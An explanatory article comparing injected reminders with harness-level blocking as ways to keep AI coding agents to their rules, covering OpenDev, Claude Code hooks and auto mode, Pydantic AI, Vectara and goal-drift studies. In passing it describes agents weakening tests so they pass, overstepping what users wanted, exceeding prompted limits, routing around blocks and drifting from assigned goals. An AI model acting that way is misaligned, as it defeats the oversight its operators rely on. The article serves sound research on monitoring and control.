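# Guiding AI agents with injected instructions compared with blocking their actions

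## What guidance and blocking each do to an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result, and choosing again until it has finished a task. Coding agents, for example, read, edit and test software on a person's computer. Developers have two broad ways to keep an agent to its task and its rules. They can guide it by adding text to what the model reads, such as an instruction not to delete files, or block it by making the surrounding software refuse some of the actions the model chooses, such as delete commands.

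Many products combine guidance and blocking by stopping an action and giving the model the reason. If the agent then behaves better, the improvement might come from the explanation, the block, or both. Separating these effects requires some understanding of what happens within a single step.

### One step of the loop

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a context and returns a completion, and "never acts on its own". The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, and the completion is the text it produces. Ordinary software called the harness does everything else, assembling the context and carrying out the model's requests. A request to run a program, edit a file or query a database is called a tool call.

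Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives a worked example for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a source file. The harness builds a context from that request, the descriptions of the available tools, any earlier conversation, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer wrote in advance). The model reads this context and outputs a tool call to run the project's tests with `npm test`. The tool call is only text naming a tool and its arguments, so nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness then runs the command and appends the output, which shows three failed tests, to the context.

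In the next step, the model reads the longer context and sends a request to open auth.ts and its test file, auth.test.ts. Then it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, which pass. Finally, it writes a message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the run.

Other coding agents work the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an almost identical cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a minimal agent for teaching and research whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code. The model keeps no memory between calls, so Ark's harness resends the whole system prompt with every request. If the agent breaks a system-prompt rule late in a run, that rule was still in the request the model had just received.

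### The two places to act

A developer can intervene before the model produces its output, by changing the context, or after it, by deciding what the harness does with the proposed call. Suppose a project has a rule that the agent must not edit test files. (The rule makes sense, since one way to make a failing test pass is to weaken the test.)

After reading context c, the model proposes action a with probability π(a | c). Guidance adds text g to the context, which changes the probability to π(a | c + g). If the instruction "do not edit test files" works, it might reduce the chance of a forbidden edit at a given step from, say, 5% to 0.5%, but the harness will still carry out the edit if the model proposes it. A block leaves π unchanged at that step and restricts which actions the harness will execute. If the block covers a proposed edit, the files don't change, however likely the model was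 to propose it.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) concludes that the harness is the natural place to govern an agent's effects, since the harness performs them. Anthropic likewise separates guidance from blocking in its permissions documentation, explaining that instructions shape what Claude tries to do, while the rules Claude Code enforces determine what it is allowed to do.

Claude Code lets developers act at both places through hooks, which are points in the loop where the harness runs a developer's own code. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can return text that the harness wraps as a "system reminder" and inserts into the conversation, where the model reads it on its next request. A hook that fires before a tool call can also return a decision to deny the call. In Anthropic's example, the model tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything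 in it. The harness passes the command to a short script, which finds `rm -rf` in it and returns "deny" with a one-line reason. The harness then drops the call and shows the reason to the model. If the script finds no match, it returns no decision, and the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks.

The timing of a hook's message matters as much as its content. A hook that fires after a tool call can send the model the same message as one that fires before it, but the tool has already run, so the message may lead the model to repair the damage but can't prevent it.

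Developers can implement many rules either as an instruction to the model or as a check that blocks its actions. Valente noticed that Ark's model occasionally proposed changes to files it had never read, which made the changes more likely to fail. He added a line to the system prompt telling the model to read every file before modifying it. Ark's harness already records each tool call and its arguments, so he could also have written a check that rejected changes to any file missing from that record. The check would have taken more work to write, but it would have enforced the rule every time.

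The choice between guidance and blocking matters more the more often agents fail to follow written instructions. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) includes a small comparison of two systems that ran similar loops, in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, with a limit of 30 iterations per phase. CodeScribe enforced the limit in code, while a system built on Claude Code stated its rules only in the prompt. The prompted agents frequently exceeded the limit, and one reached 67 iterations. No CodeScribe phase exceeded it, but this is nearly guaranteed when code enforces the limit, so the prompted agents' overruns are the more informative result. They come from only three cases, against eight for CodeScribe, and the two systems also handled memory differently. Still, the prompted agents often overran a numerical limit, which is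 about as unambiguous as an instruction gets.

### Does text arrive, and does the stop bind?

Asking whether an agent was "stopped" or "corrected" combines two separate questions. One is whether corrective text reaches the model. The other is whether the stop binds, meaning that the model cannot get the same call through by repeating it. Either can be true without the other, which gives four cases.

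| Case | Does corrective text reach the model? | Does a stop bind? | What happens when the agent tries to edit auth.test.ts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | The edit goes through. |
| Reminder | Yes | No | The model has read "test files are read-only", but the edit goes through. |
| Advisory interception | Yes | No | The harness holds the first attempt and returns a correction. A second attempt goes through. |
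| Silent block | No | Yes | Every attempt fails, with no reason given. |
| Explained block | Yes | Yes | Every attempt fails, and the model reads "test files are read-only; fix auth.ts instead". |

(The table has five rows because two quite different methods share the case of text without a binding stop.)

This table helps in working out what an experiment has shown. If agents with an explained block do better than agents with nothing, we can't tell whether the explanation or the block helped, because the agents got both. Comparing the explained block with a silent block isolates the effect of the text, since both stop the action. Comparing it with an advisory interception comes close to isolating the effect of the binding force, since both hold the first attempt and return the same correction, but only the advisory interception lets the second attempt through.

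Most familiar controls fit somewhere in the table, though a few need care.

A system prompt gives an agent instructions but doesn't block its actions. In a fair experiment, every condition gets the same system prompt, so "baseline" normally means an agent with that prompt and no added guidance or blocking.

A reminder is text that the harness inserts during a run, on a schedule or when something triggers it, and the agent can ignore it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent called OpenDev whose harness places a short message right before the next model call. The harness limits how many times it repeats some of these messages, and if the agent still does not respond, the harness lets it continue as it chose.

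Permission rules in Claude Code always apply to the calls they match, but the text the model receives varies. A rule against `rm` commands leaves the command-line tool available but blocks matching calls. The model gets a rejection message as the result of its call, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A rule against the whole tool removes it from the context, so the model makes no call and gets no rejection message. Similarly, a person who answers "No" to a permission prompt can add a comment, which the model receives as the reason before continuing its work. Without a comment, "No" ends the turn in the main conversation.

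A sandbox limits file and network access for everything that runs inside it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes limits that the user sets in advance instead of approving each command. The operating system enforces them, and Anthropic notes that they also cover any scripts and subprocesses that a command starts. By itself, a sandbox is close to a silent block, because a forbidden command fails with only the system's error. Bolin explains that Codex's harness also inserts a message before the user's first request, describing the sandbox's file permissions and network access. This message only guides the model. The sandbox would enforce the same limits without it, but the model would have little warning of them before a command failed.

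Ending the run stops the agent's permitted work along with the forbidden action. A Claude Code hook can end the run by returning `continue: false`, and a cap on the number of turns has the same effect. In the auth.ts example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the agent fixed anything. The agent cannot ignore this kind of stop, but the model does not see any explanation for it unless somebody resumes the conversation.

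A block can be more or less silent. Seeing a call fail three times gives the model some information, even if nobody told it the reason. A block binds only in the sense that repeating the same call will not work. The agent may still be able to reach the same result by a different route, depending on how much the block covers.

### Small failure rates over many steps

It may seem pedantic to insist on the difference between 1% and zero. For a chatbot that answers one question it perhaps would be. Agents take many steps, though, and each step is another chance to break a rule. If the probability of a violation at each step is p, and the steps are independent, then

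$$P(\text{at least one violation in } n \text{ steps}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If an agent follows a rule 99% of the time, its chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same calculation for correct steps and finds that the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. Better guidance that cuts the violation rate to 0.1% per step lowers the chance of a violation in 100 steps to about 10%, but over 1,000 steps it climbs back to 63%. A block that fully covers the forbidden action keeps the rate of executed violations at zero, however long the run is.

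That formula depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent, which is probably wrong. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long chains of dependent requests to software services. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. If segments failed independently, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because the benchmark graded chains only on the final answer and the earlier checks that later work depended on. The rest plausibly arises because an agent that copes with the early segments of a task tends to cope with the later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and suggests that runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong.

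Clustering of that kind can greatly change the chance that a run contains a violation. If nine runs in ten never break the rule and the tenth breaks it on 10% of its steps, the average rate is still 1% per step, but the chance that a given 100-step run contains a violation falls from 63% to about 10%. The average number of violations per run is one in both cases. Clustering therefore doesn't change the expected total damage if each violation does separate damage, but it greatly reduces that total if a single leaked password is as bad as ten.

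Dependence can also make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* collects several results consistent with the risk of failure rising after a first error, though most of them are observational, and hard tasks might cause both the first error and the later ones. Such a rise would lead to more violations after the first without changing the chance of the first. If the risk also rises as the run gets longer, a 1% rate measured over the early steps will understate it. All of this evidence concerns failed tasks rather than broken rules, so the 63% is better read as a warning about scale than as a forecast.

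### What a fair comparison has to measure

Guidance reduces how often an agent attempts a forbidden action, while a block reduces how many attempts succeed. A comparison that starts by counting violations therefore needs to count both attempted and executed ones. If an experiment records only executed violations, any block without gaps will look perfect, and the results won't show whether the agent kept trying.

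An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so the second measure is how much of the permitted work the agent completes. When people need the same job done reliably, researchers use Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a Pass^5 of only 59%.

Reducing overblocking, the refusal of permitted actions, can let more violations through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this tradeoff for auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a guard, a separate language model that judges proposed actions before they run. The guard first applies a quick filter, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's own staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%.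 But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic was also measuring its own product.

The effect of a 0.4% overblocking rate also grows with the number of steps. Over 100 harmless calls, again assuming independence, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is about 33%. Anthropic keeps these refusals from ending the session by returning the denial with a reason and letting the agent continue, so a mistake usually leads to only one retry.

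The overhead of guidance and blocking includes retries, the guard's own computation, the delay it adds, and the extra text that guidance adds to the model's context. Valente points out that a longer system prompt makes every request more expensive because the harness resends it each time.

The remaining measure is how often the system interrupts a person. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they are approving, so asking a human to approve each action is less safe than it seems. Auto mode calls for a human only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the process instead.

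## How reminders are built and delivered

An agent can follow its system prompt early in a run and then gradually stop, even though the instructions are still in its context. Developers counteract this with reminders, which repeat a piece of guidance close to the decision it concerns.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes OpenDev's reminder system in detail. In its main example, the system prompt tells an agent to run the tests after every edit. The agent does so for a few turns, but after 20 tool calls, with file contents and command output filling the context, it stops. The paper says this fading begins at about 15 tool calls in one passage and at 30 or more in others, and attributes it to the growing distance between the system prompt and the end of the context. These claims are a developer's observations rather than measurements.

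### OpenDev's detectors

On each pass through the loop, OpenDev's harness checks the conversation for eight specific failures. The checks are fairly simple, such as counting consecutive reads or matching an error message against known patterns.

| What the harness detects | What the reminder does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call failed and the agent did not retry | Gives recovery advice for that type of error | 3 per series of errors |
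| The agent made five or more read-only calls in a row | Tells it to break off exploring | Not stated |
| The agent may retry a call that the user denied | Tells it not to | Not stated |
| The agent tries to finish with open items on its todo list | Lists the open items | 2 per run |
| The agent keeps working after completing every item | Tells it to wrap up | 1 per run |
| The user approved a plan and the agent has not followed through | Restates the plan and its steps | 1 per run |
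| A subagent (a helper agent with its own context) returned results that the agent has not used | Asks it to combine them into an answer | Not stated |
| The agent finished with an empty message | Asks for a short summary of the outcome | 1 per run |

When a detector fires, the harness looks up the matching template in a plain text file and fills in details such as the names of the open items. It then checks a counter to see whether this reminder has reached its limit. If it hasn't, the harness adds the reminder to the end of the conversation and calls the model, so the reminder is the last thing the model reads before it chooses its next action.

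The paper counts 24 templates, although its category totals add up to 26. Some don't correct the agent. Four handle the switch from a phase in which the model only reasons to one in which it acts, and two prompt another component to retry after it produces malformed data.

### An agent that stops too early

The paper illustrates the system with an agent that declares itself finished while one item on its todo list is still open. Suppose the agent's list for a bug fix is to find the bug, fix it, and add a test. It completes the first two, writes "The bug is fixed", and makes no tool call. In a basic loop, that message ends the run, and the user finds out later that the test is missing.

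When the agent tries to finish, OpenDev's harness runs three checks in a fixed order: whether the last tool call failed, whether the todo list has open items, and whether the closing message was empty. The second check finds an open item for a test the agent hasn't written. The harness puts the item's name into a reminder template, confirms that it has sent fewer than two of these reminders in the run, and adds the reminder. The agent then writes the test and marks the item as done, and its next attempt to finish succeeds.

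An agent that ignores the reminder gets one more, after which the run ends without the test.

The agent can also finish by calling a tool named `task_complete`. The harness then rejects the call and returns the list of open items, again at most twice per run. So this works as an advisory interception, although the paper presents it as a reminder.

That makes it harder to tell what helped. The agent may have resumed work because the message named the missing test, or because any extra turn would have given it a chance to notice the test was missing. A fair test would include a harness that sends only "continue" at the same moment, but the paper doesn't include one.

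The detector also checks only the list, not the work. If the agent marks "add a test" as done without writing one, or replaces the list with a shorter one, the harness doesn't detect a problem. OpenDev's system prompt instructs the agent to mark an item complete when it has done the work implicitly, which relies largely on the model's own assessment. The prompt also states that the system will remind the agent about unfinished items, so the message shouldn't be unexpected.

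### Why the reminders look the way they do

OpenDev sends reminders in response to events rather than on a schedule, so each one can be short and relevant. The paper argues that repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would waste tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) on instructions the agent doesn't currently need.

Triggered reminders require somebody to foresee each failure and write a detector for it. None of the eight detectors checks whether the agent ran the tests after an edit, even though that was the paper's leading example. Triggers can also misfire. Five reads in a row may be a sign of aimless exploration, or they may be necessary to fix a bug spread over six files. A fixed schedule avoids both problems and suits rules that software can't easily check, such as "stay focused on the original request", but it will often fire when nothing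 is wrong.

Early versions of OpenDev answered every failed tool call with a generic "try again". It now sends more specific reminders based on six types of error: missing permissions, missing files, failed edits, syntax errors, rate limits and timeouts. For example, an edit often fails because the text the agent wanted to replace no longer matches the file. OpenDev then reminds the agent that the file has changed since the agent last read it, and tells it to read the file again and retry the edit with the current content. It does this because, according to the paper, a raw error message doesn't show how to recover, and agents often responded to one by apologizing without trying again.

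OpenDev's system prompt already contains almost the same advice about failed edits. This follows the paper's general rule that reminders reinforce existing instructions rather than introduce new ones. If a reminder's template is missing, the agent still has the original instruction. Advice also has to match the tools the agent has, because generic hints that recommended an unavailable tool sent agents into loops of failed attempts.

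OpenDev delivers its reminders as though the user had typed them. Each message in a model's context carries a role label. "System" normally marks the developer's instructions, and "user" marks what the person writes. According to the paper, another system message barely stands out after 40 turns, while the model treats a user message as something that has just happened and needs a response. In early experiments, models reportedly followed the reminders less often when they were sent in the system role.

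This argument conflates a message's role with its position. A harness can also put a system message at the end of the conversation, so recency alone is not a reason to prefer the user role. The paper also describes its own design inconsistently. Its section on error recovery describes the recovery messages as system messages, but the same templates appear in the catalog of reminders that supposedly use the user role.

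OpenDev limits how often reminders repeat because, before it had limits, some reminders fired on every pass through the agent's loop, and the agent kept responding to them instead of doing its task. The paper adds that a message repeated every turn becomes noise that the model learns to ignore. The specific limits, such as three attempts at error recovery, came from watching runs fail and adjusting.

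The harness responds more firmly to repeated identical calls. It computes a fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments, and keeps the 20 most recent. If one fingerprint appears three times among them, the harness skips the call and warns the model to try a different approach. If the agent makes the same call again, the harness pauses the run and asks the user whether to allow it. The paper justifies the pause by arguing that models can ignore inserted text, such as the harness's 24 reminders, but can't bypass a halt.

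It is unclear how much of this reasoning is right. The paper claims that OpenDev works "measurably better" with reminders and that specific error messages "substantially improved recovery rates", but it reports no measurements of either, and its conclusion acknowledges the lack of systematic quantitative evaluation. The most useful experiment would run the same tasks with and without reminders. Others would vary the role while keeping the wording and position fixed, compare different limits, and count how often each detector fires on an agent that was doing fine. Until then, the design choices are plausible hypotheses from a developer who saw agents fail in these ways.

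### Reminders in other harnesses

Claude Code's hooks let the developer choose the detector. Anthropic lists more than 30 events that can trigger a hook, including when the user submits a prompt, when a tool call ends, and when Claude finishes responding. Another event occurs between the end of a batch of parallel tool calls and the next model call, which is about where OpenDev runs several of its checks. A hook can run a shell script, send a request to a web service, or prompt another language model, and a filter can restrict it to particular tools. A developer could therefore build the test reminder that OpenDev lacks, using a script that runs after each tool call, records edits and test runs, and returns a message after, say, the third edit without a test.

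Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, schedules reminders by counting requests to the model. According to Pydantic's *System Reminders*, a reminder with an interval of 3 fires on every third request. The developer can add a condition that must also be met for the reminder to fire, and can cap the number of firings per run. To trigger reminders without a schedule, the developer can supply a function that runs before every request and returns either a message or nothing. Pydantic's example returns "Wrap up soon." once a run has passed 20 steps.

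Two ready-made functions deal with drift from the user's goal. The first adds a fixed message that refers the model to the user's first request and prompts it to check that its next action advances that request. This requires no extra model call. The second has another model read a condensed transcript, by default on every tenth request, and write a short reminder for the situation. This gives specific wording without the need to predict each failure, but it requires an extra model call, and the reminder could be wrong. If the second model fails to respond, the harness uses the fixed message instead.

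Vectara, which offers a platform for running agents, attaches reminders to user messages and tool results. In Vectara's *Reminders*, the developer sets how many of these events to skip at the start and how often the reminder fires after that. For example, a reminder that skips six user messages and then fires on every fourth appears with messages 7, 11 and 15. The platform counts user messages and tool results separately, so a burst of tool calls doesn't change when reminders appear with user messages.

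A Vectara reminder can include session details, such as a customer's service tier, but the platform fixes these when the session starts. A reminder therefore couldn't list the items still open on a todo list. The platform is better suited to standing rules, such as citing sources after each search, than to corrections.

The three also label the text differently from OpenDev and from one another. Pydantic sends reminders in the system role, which gives them the authority of the developer's instructions. It therefore tells developers to return only text they wrote themselves, and it sends text from the second model in the user role, marked as generated. Vectara appends the reminder to the user's message or to the tool's result, so it looks like part of that message or result. Claude Code marks hook text as a "system reminder" within the conversation. Whether a model should trust text that arrives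 in each of these ways matters for security as well as compliance. None of the three companies' pages reports an experiment showing which label works best.

### What stays in the context and what it costs

Processing the whole context for every request would be expensive, so many providers offer prompt caching. They save the processed form of a request's opening text and reuse it, at a lower price, when the next request begins with exactly the same text. If any of that text changes, the provider must process everything after the change again.

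Caching is a strong reason to put reminders at the end of the conversation, apart from any effect on the model's behavior. If a harness adds a 30-token reminder to the end of a 50,000-token conversation, the provider has only 30 more tokens to process. If it adds the reminder to the system prompt, which comes first, the provider has to process almost the entire conversation again. According to OpenDev's paper, caching saves about 88% of the input cost of the cached text, so a harness that changed its system prompt for every reminder would lose much of that saving.

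The harness can then either keep the reminder in later requests or remove it. OpenDev's pseudocode adds recovery messages to the same session record as the rest of the conversation, which suggests that they stay. Keeping them leaves the cached text intact, but old messages can become misleading. For example, a reminder that one item is open remains in the context after the agent has completed that item.

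By default, Pydantic AI includes a reminder in one request only, after the cached part, so with an interval of 5 the model receives it in one request out of five. Pydantic acknowledges that such a reminder makes guidance recent but doesn't keep a rule in force, so anything the model must follow at every step belongs in the standing instructions.

Some guidance needs to last for more than one request but isn't relevant to every request. Pydantic's example is "Run the tests and report any failures before you finish". An agent may still need this instruction several tool calls later, so the developer can make such a reminder permanent. Each time it fires, it adds another copy to the conversation, and every later request includes all the copies so far.

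The difference in volume is considerable. Take a 30-token reminder that fires on every tenth request of a 100-request run. If each copy lasts for one request, the model reads 10 copies, or 300 tokens. If the copies are permanent, the first appears in 91 requests, the second in 81, and so on, for a total of 460 appearances and 13,800 tokens. With a reminder on every request, the totals are 3,000 tokens and 151,500. In general, the cost of permanent copies grows with the square of the run's length:

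$$\text{copies read} \approx \frac{R^2}{2N}$$

where R is the number of requests and N is the interval between reminders. Caching makes most of these tokens cheaper, but they still take up room in the context.

For some models, Anthropic preserves earlier reasoning between requests, and deleting an old reminder would invalidate all the reasoning that came after it. Pydantic AI therefore keeps sending every old reminder but marks it to expire, on Anthropic models that support this. Anthropic's servers hide the reminder from the model once the next request arrives, and it no longer uses any tokens.

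Vectara adds reminders only to what the model reads and leaves the original messages unchanged in its session log. Its documentation doesn't mention prompt caching, but the effect on caching would depend on whether a later request still includes the reminder beside the old message. If the platform drops it, the new request stops matching the cached one at that message, and the provider has to process everything from there again. Vectara advises keeping reminders short and suggests that a 300-token reminder probably belongs in the system prompt.

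In very long runs, the harness eventually has to replace older conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Vectara restarts its counters when this happens, so a reminder that skips the first six messages will skip six more after every compaction. This makes sense if reminders are only necessary once the system prompt is far from the end of the context, since compaction brings the two closer together. Claude Code developers can instead send a reminder right after compaction, using a hook that fires when the session restarts.

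Compaction may also cause a problem for OpenDev because it labels reminders as user messages. OpenDev instructs its summarizing model to preserve all user messages "verbatim or near-verbatim". Unless the harness filters out the reminders first, an old reminder about an unfinished test could enter the summary as one of the user's own requests. Pydantic AI avoids this by keeping its permanent reminders in the system role, so its summarizer never attributes them to the user.

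## How models respond to reminders over long runs

OpenDev's paper attributes fading to distance, because after 20 tool calls the system prompt is far back in the context. Experiments on long runs suggest that distance alone matters less than the content in between, particularly the record of what the agent has already done. That record still influences the model when a reminder is added near the end of the context, so the reminder may fix less of the problem than it would if distance were the only cause.

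### Whether instructions fade

Some early evidence comes from chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test a copy at a given round, they went back to that point in the conversation, swapped in a question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and ran a short program to estimate whether the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

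Li and colleagues suspected that compliance fell because the model attended less to the system prompt. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of the weight stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other speaker's turn. If the model had spread its attention evenly over a growing text, the decline would have been smooth. This measurement covers only one of the model's many attention components in 12 conversations, and it doesn't show that the drop in attention caused the drop in compliance.

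Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied an agent that used tools to manage a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards profit, without directly telling it to change its goal. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited its goal, compared with runs without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a drift score of 0.2.

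All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. When the goal was profit and the models were pressured to lower emissions, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt that began "Remember: your one and only goal is to maximize profits" nearly eliminated the drift. At least in this case, better wording at the start achieved what developers often use reminders to do.

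Stronger wording did not always prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly, even after 64 simulated quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were also worse at selling the stocks they had bought for profit than at choosing the right stocks to buy.

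The researchers then tested whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, even though the system prompt was just as far away. Next, they kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these responses, which suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past turns.

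The second test is weak evidence because an agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without having taken up a different goal. Most of the correlations behind the result were also not statistically significant. The first test is more persuasive, although a model can probably ignore one endlessly repeated token more easily than the same length of real work.

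### Drift that one model takes over from another

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the fund simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

The researchers then gave each model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal, and had it continue for 10 more steps. The system prompt still stated the correct goal. Without a separate reasoning phase, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally continued the drift. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version with a change of goal.

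Many of the models that failed this longer version invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. A reminder of the goal might not have helped them much, since their new investments already seemed to reflect it. More specific instructions sometimes helped. When the system prompt stated that the available budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini went from partial to full recovery in the pressure test, but most other models improved slightly or not at all.

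It is unclear how often drift would carry over in practice. The pressure test used one drifted transcript, and most models recovered well in a similar simulation of a hospital emergency room. Still, developers whose harness passes a failing run to a stronger model probably shouldn't assume that model will correct the run's course. Starting it in a fresh context with a short summary of the work so far might be safer than giving it the whole transcript, though Menon and colleagues did not test that.

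### Drift in real coding sessions

Simulated funds make drift easy to measure, but they don't show what happens in ordinary work. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of Claude Code and Codex. At various points in each session, they copied the context, added an unrelated question to the copy, and discarded the copy after a model answered, so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

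One question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In a fresh chat, a model may reply that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it may choose Python. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an AI assistant's usual manner. The researchers subtracted this score from the same model's score after meaningless filler of the same length.

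On one long session, 17 of 23 models dropped by at least 0.3 points. The drop usually came early and then levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step, and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller late in a session than near the start, and compaction made almost no difference. Text from unrelated coding sessions had about the same effect as the model's actual session. At least for this behavior, the cause seems to be a context full of coding work rather than a gradual weakening of the instruction.

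Some newer models still have this problem. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, more than any other model they tested. Claude Fable 5.1 drifted by 0.16 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge, and the scores from five judge models differed even on whether the average change across the 57 sessions was positive or negative. A model that names a favorite language may still be doing its job. For three models, the next tool call was more accurate with a real session in the context than with an unrelated one, probably because the real session contained the relevant file names and errors.

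### What happens when the instruction is repeated

Li and colleagues reinserted the whole system prompt before the user's messages, which improved compliance, especially in later rounds. However, they didn't compare this with inserting other text, so the benefit might not have come from the instruction itself.

Ding and colleagues compared their main reminder with inserted exchanges of the same shape about unrelated things, such as unit conversions. The reminder, about 78 tokens long, told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then asked for shell commands on a single line and gave an example. They tested each version on Claude Sonnet 5 in 10 sessions.

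| Text inserted | Mean score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Request for short headings, with an example | 1.90 |
| Request for unit conversions, with an example | 2.00 |
| Request for numbered lists, with an example | 2.16 |
| Reminder about identity and format, with an example | 2.91 |
| The same instructions before the session and again before the question, without an example | 2.99 |

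The unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and nearly half of the reminder's improvement. Some of the benefit therefore came from interrupting the session with any short, tidy exchange, and the rest came from the reminder's content. The last row shows that plainly repeating the reminder's instructions worked just as well, so the improvement didn't depend on the reminder's particular design.

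A single identity reminder kept the score near its maximum even when the test question came 100 messages later, and repeating it every 30 messages added little. Restating the session's original goal word for word did much worse, and the score fell over time towards its level with no reminder. The comparison was unfair, though, because the identity reminder practically gave the model the answer to the test questions, while the goal was unrelated to them. The result suggests that reminders should address the specific behavior the developer wants to change, but it doesn't show that goal reminders fail to keep agents on task.

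In the same study, four Claude models scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher when the reminder was in a recent user message than when similar identity instructions were in the system prompt. This result fits OpenDev's design, but the message's role and position changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

These tests measure how a model talks and formats its output, so they don't show whether a reminder would stop a frontier agent from editing forbidden files halfway through a real task.

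### A model of drift that levels off

If drift levels off, reminders might lower the level at which it settles. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, developed a mathematical model of this idea. At each turn, they compared the tested model's predictions for its output with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the user's original goal. They measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

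$$D_{KL}(q \parallel p)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and p(y) is the probability that the reference gives it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The reference gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the tested model gives them 50% each. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly, and it grows quickly when the tested model gives high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the reference.

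Dongre and colleagues describe how this divergence changes from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t$$

The term g is the systematic tendency to rise or fall from the current level, η is random noise, and δ is the reduction due to a reminder. To estimate the tendency from data, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change at each turn. Divergence stops changing on average when a + bD = 0, so its equilibrium is

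$$D^*=-\frac{a}{b}$$

For example, if a = 10 and b = −0.5, the equilibrium is 20. The expected change is −5 at a divergence of 30 and +5 at a divergence of 10, so divergence tends to return to 20 from either side. If a reminder reduces divergence by 2 at every turn, the expected change becomes 8 − 0.5D and the equilibrium falls to 16. A reminder that reduces divergence by δ at every turn lowers the equilibrium by δ/|b|, so reminders have a larger effect when the pull back to equilibrium is weak. With a = 5 and b = −0.25, the equilibrium is also 20, but the same reminder lowers it to 12.

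A single reminder has only a temporary effect in this model. In the first example, it lowers divergence from 20 to 18, but divergence rises to 19 on the next turn and 19.5 on the one after. For the change to last, the harness has to keep sending reminders, or the old reminder has to keep working while it remains in the context.

The researchers tested reminders in two settings. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the tested models played the customers and received reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. In the second setting, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points, while the user made requests that conflicted with those rules. This task lasted eight turns, with reminders at turns 3 and 6.

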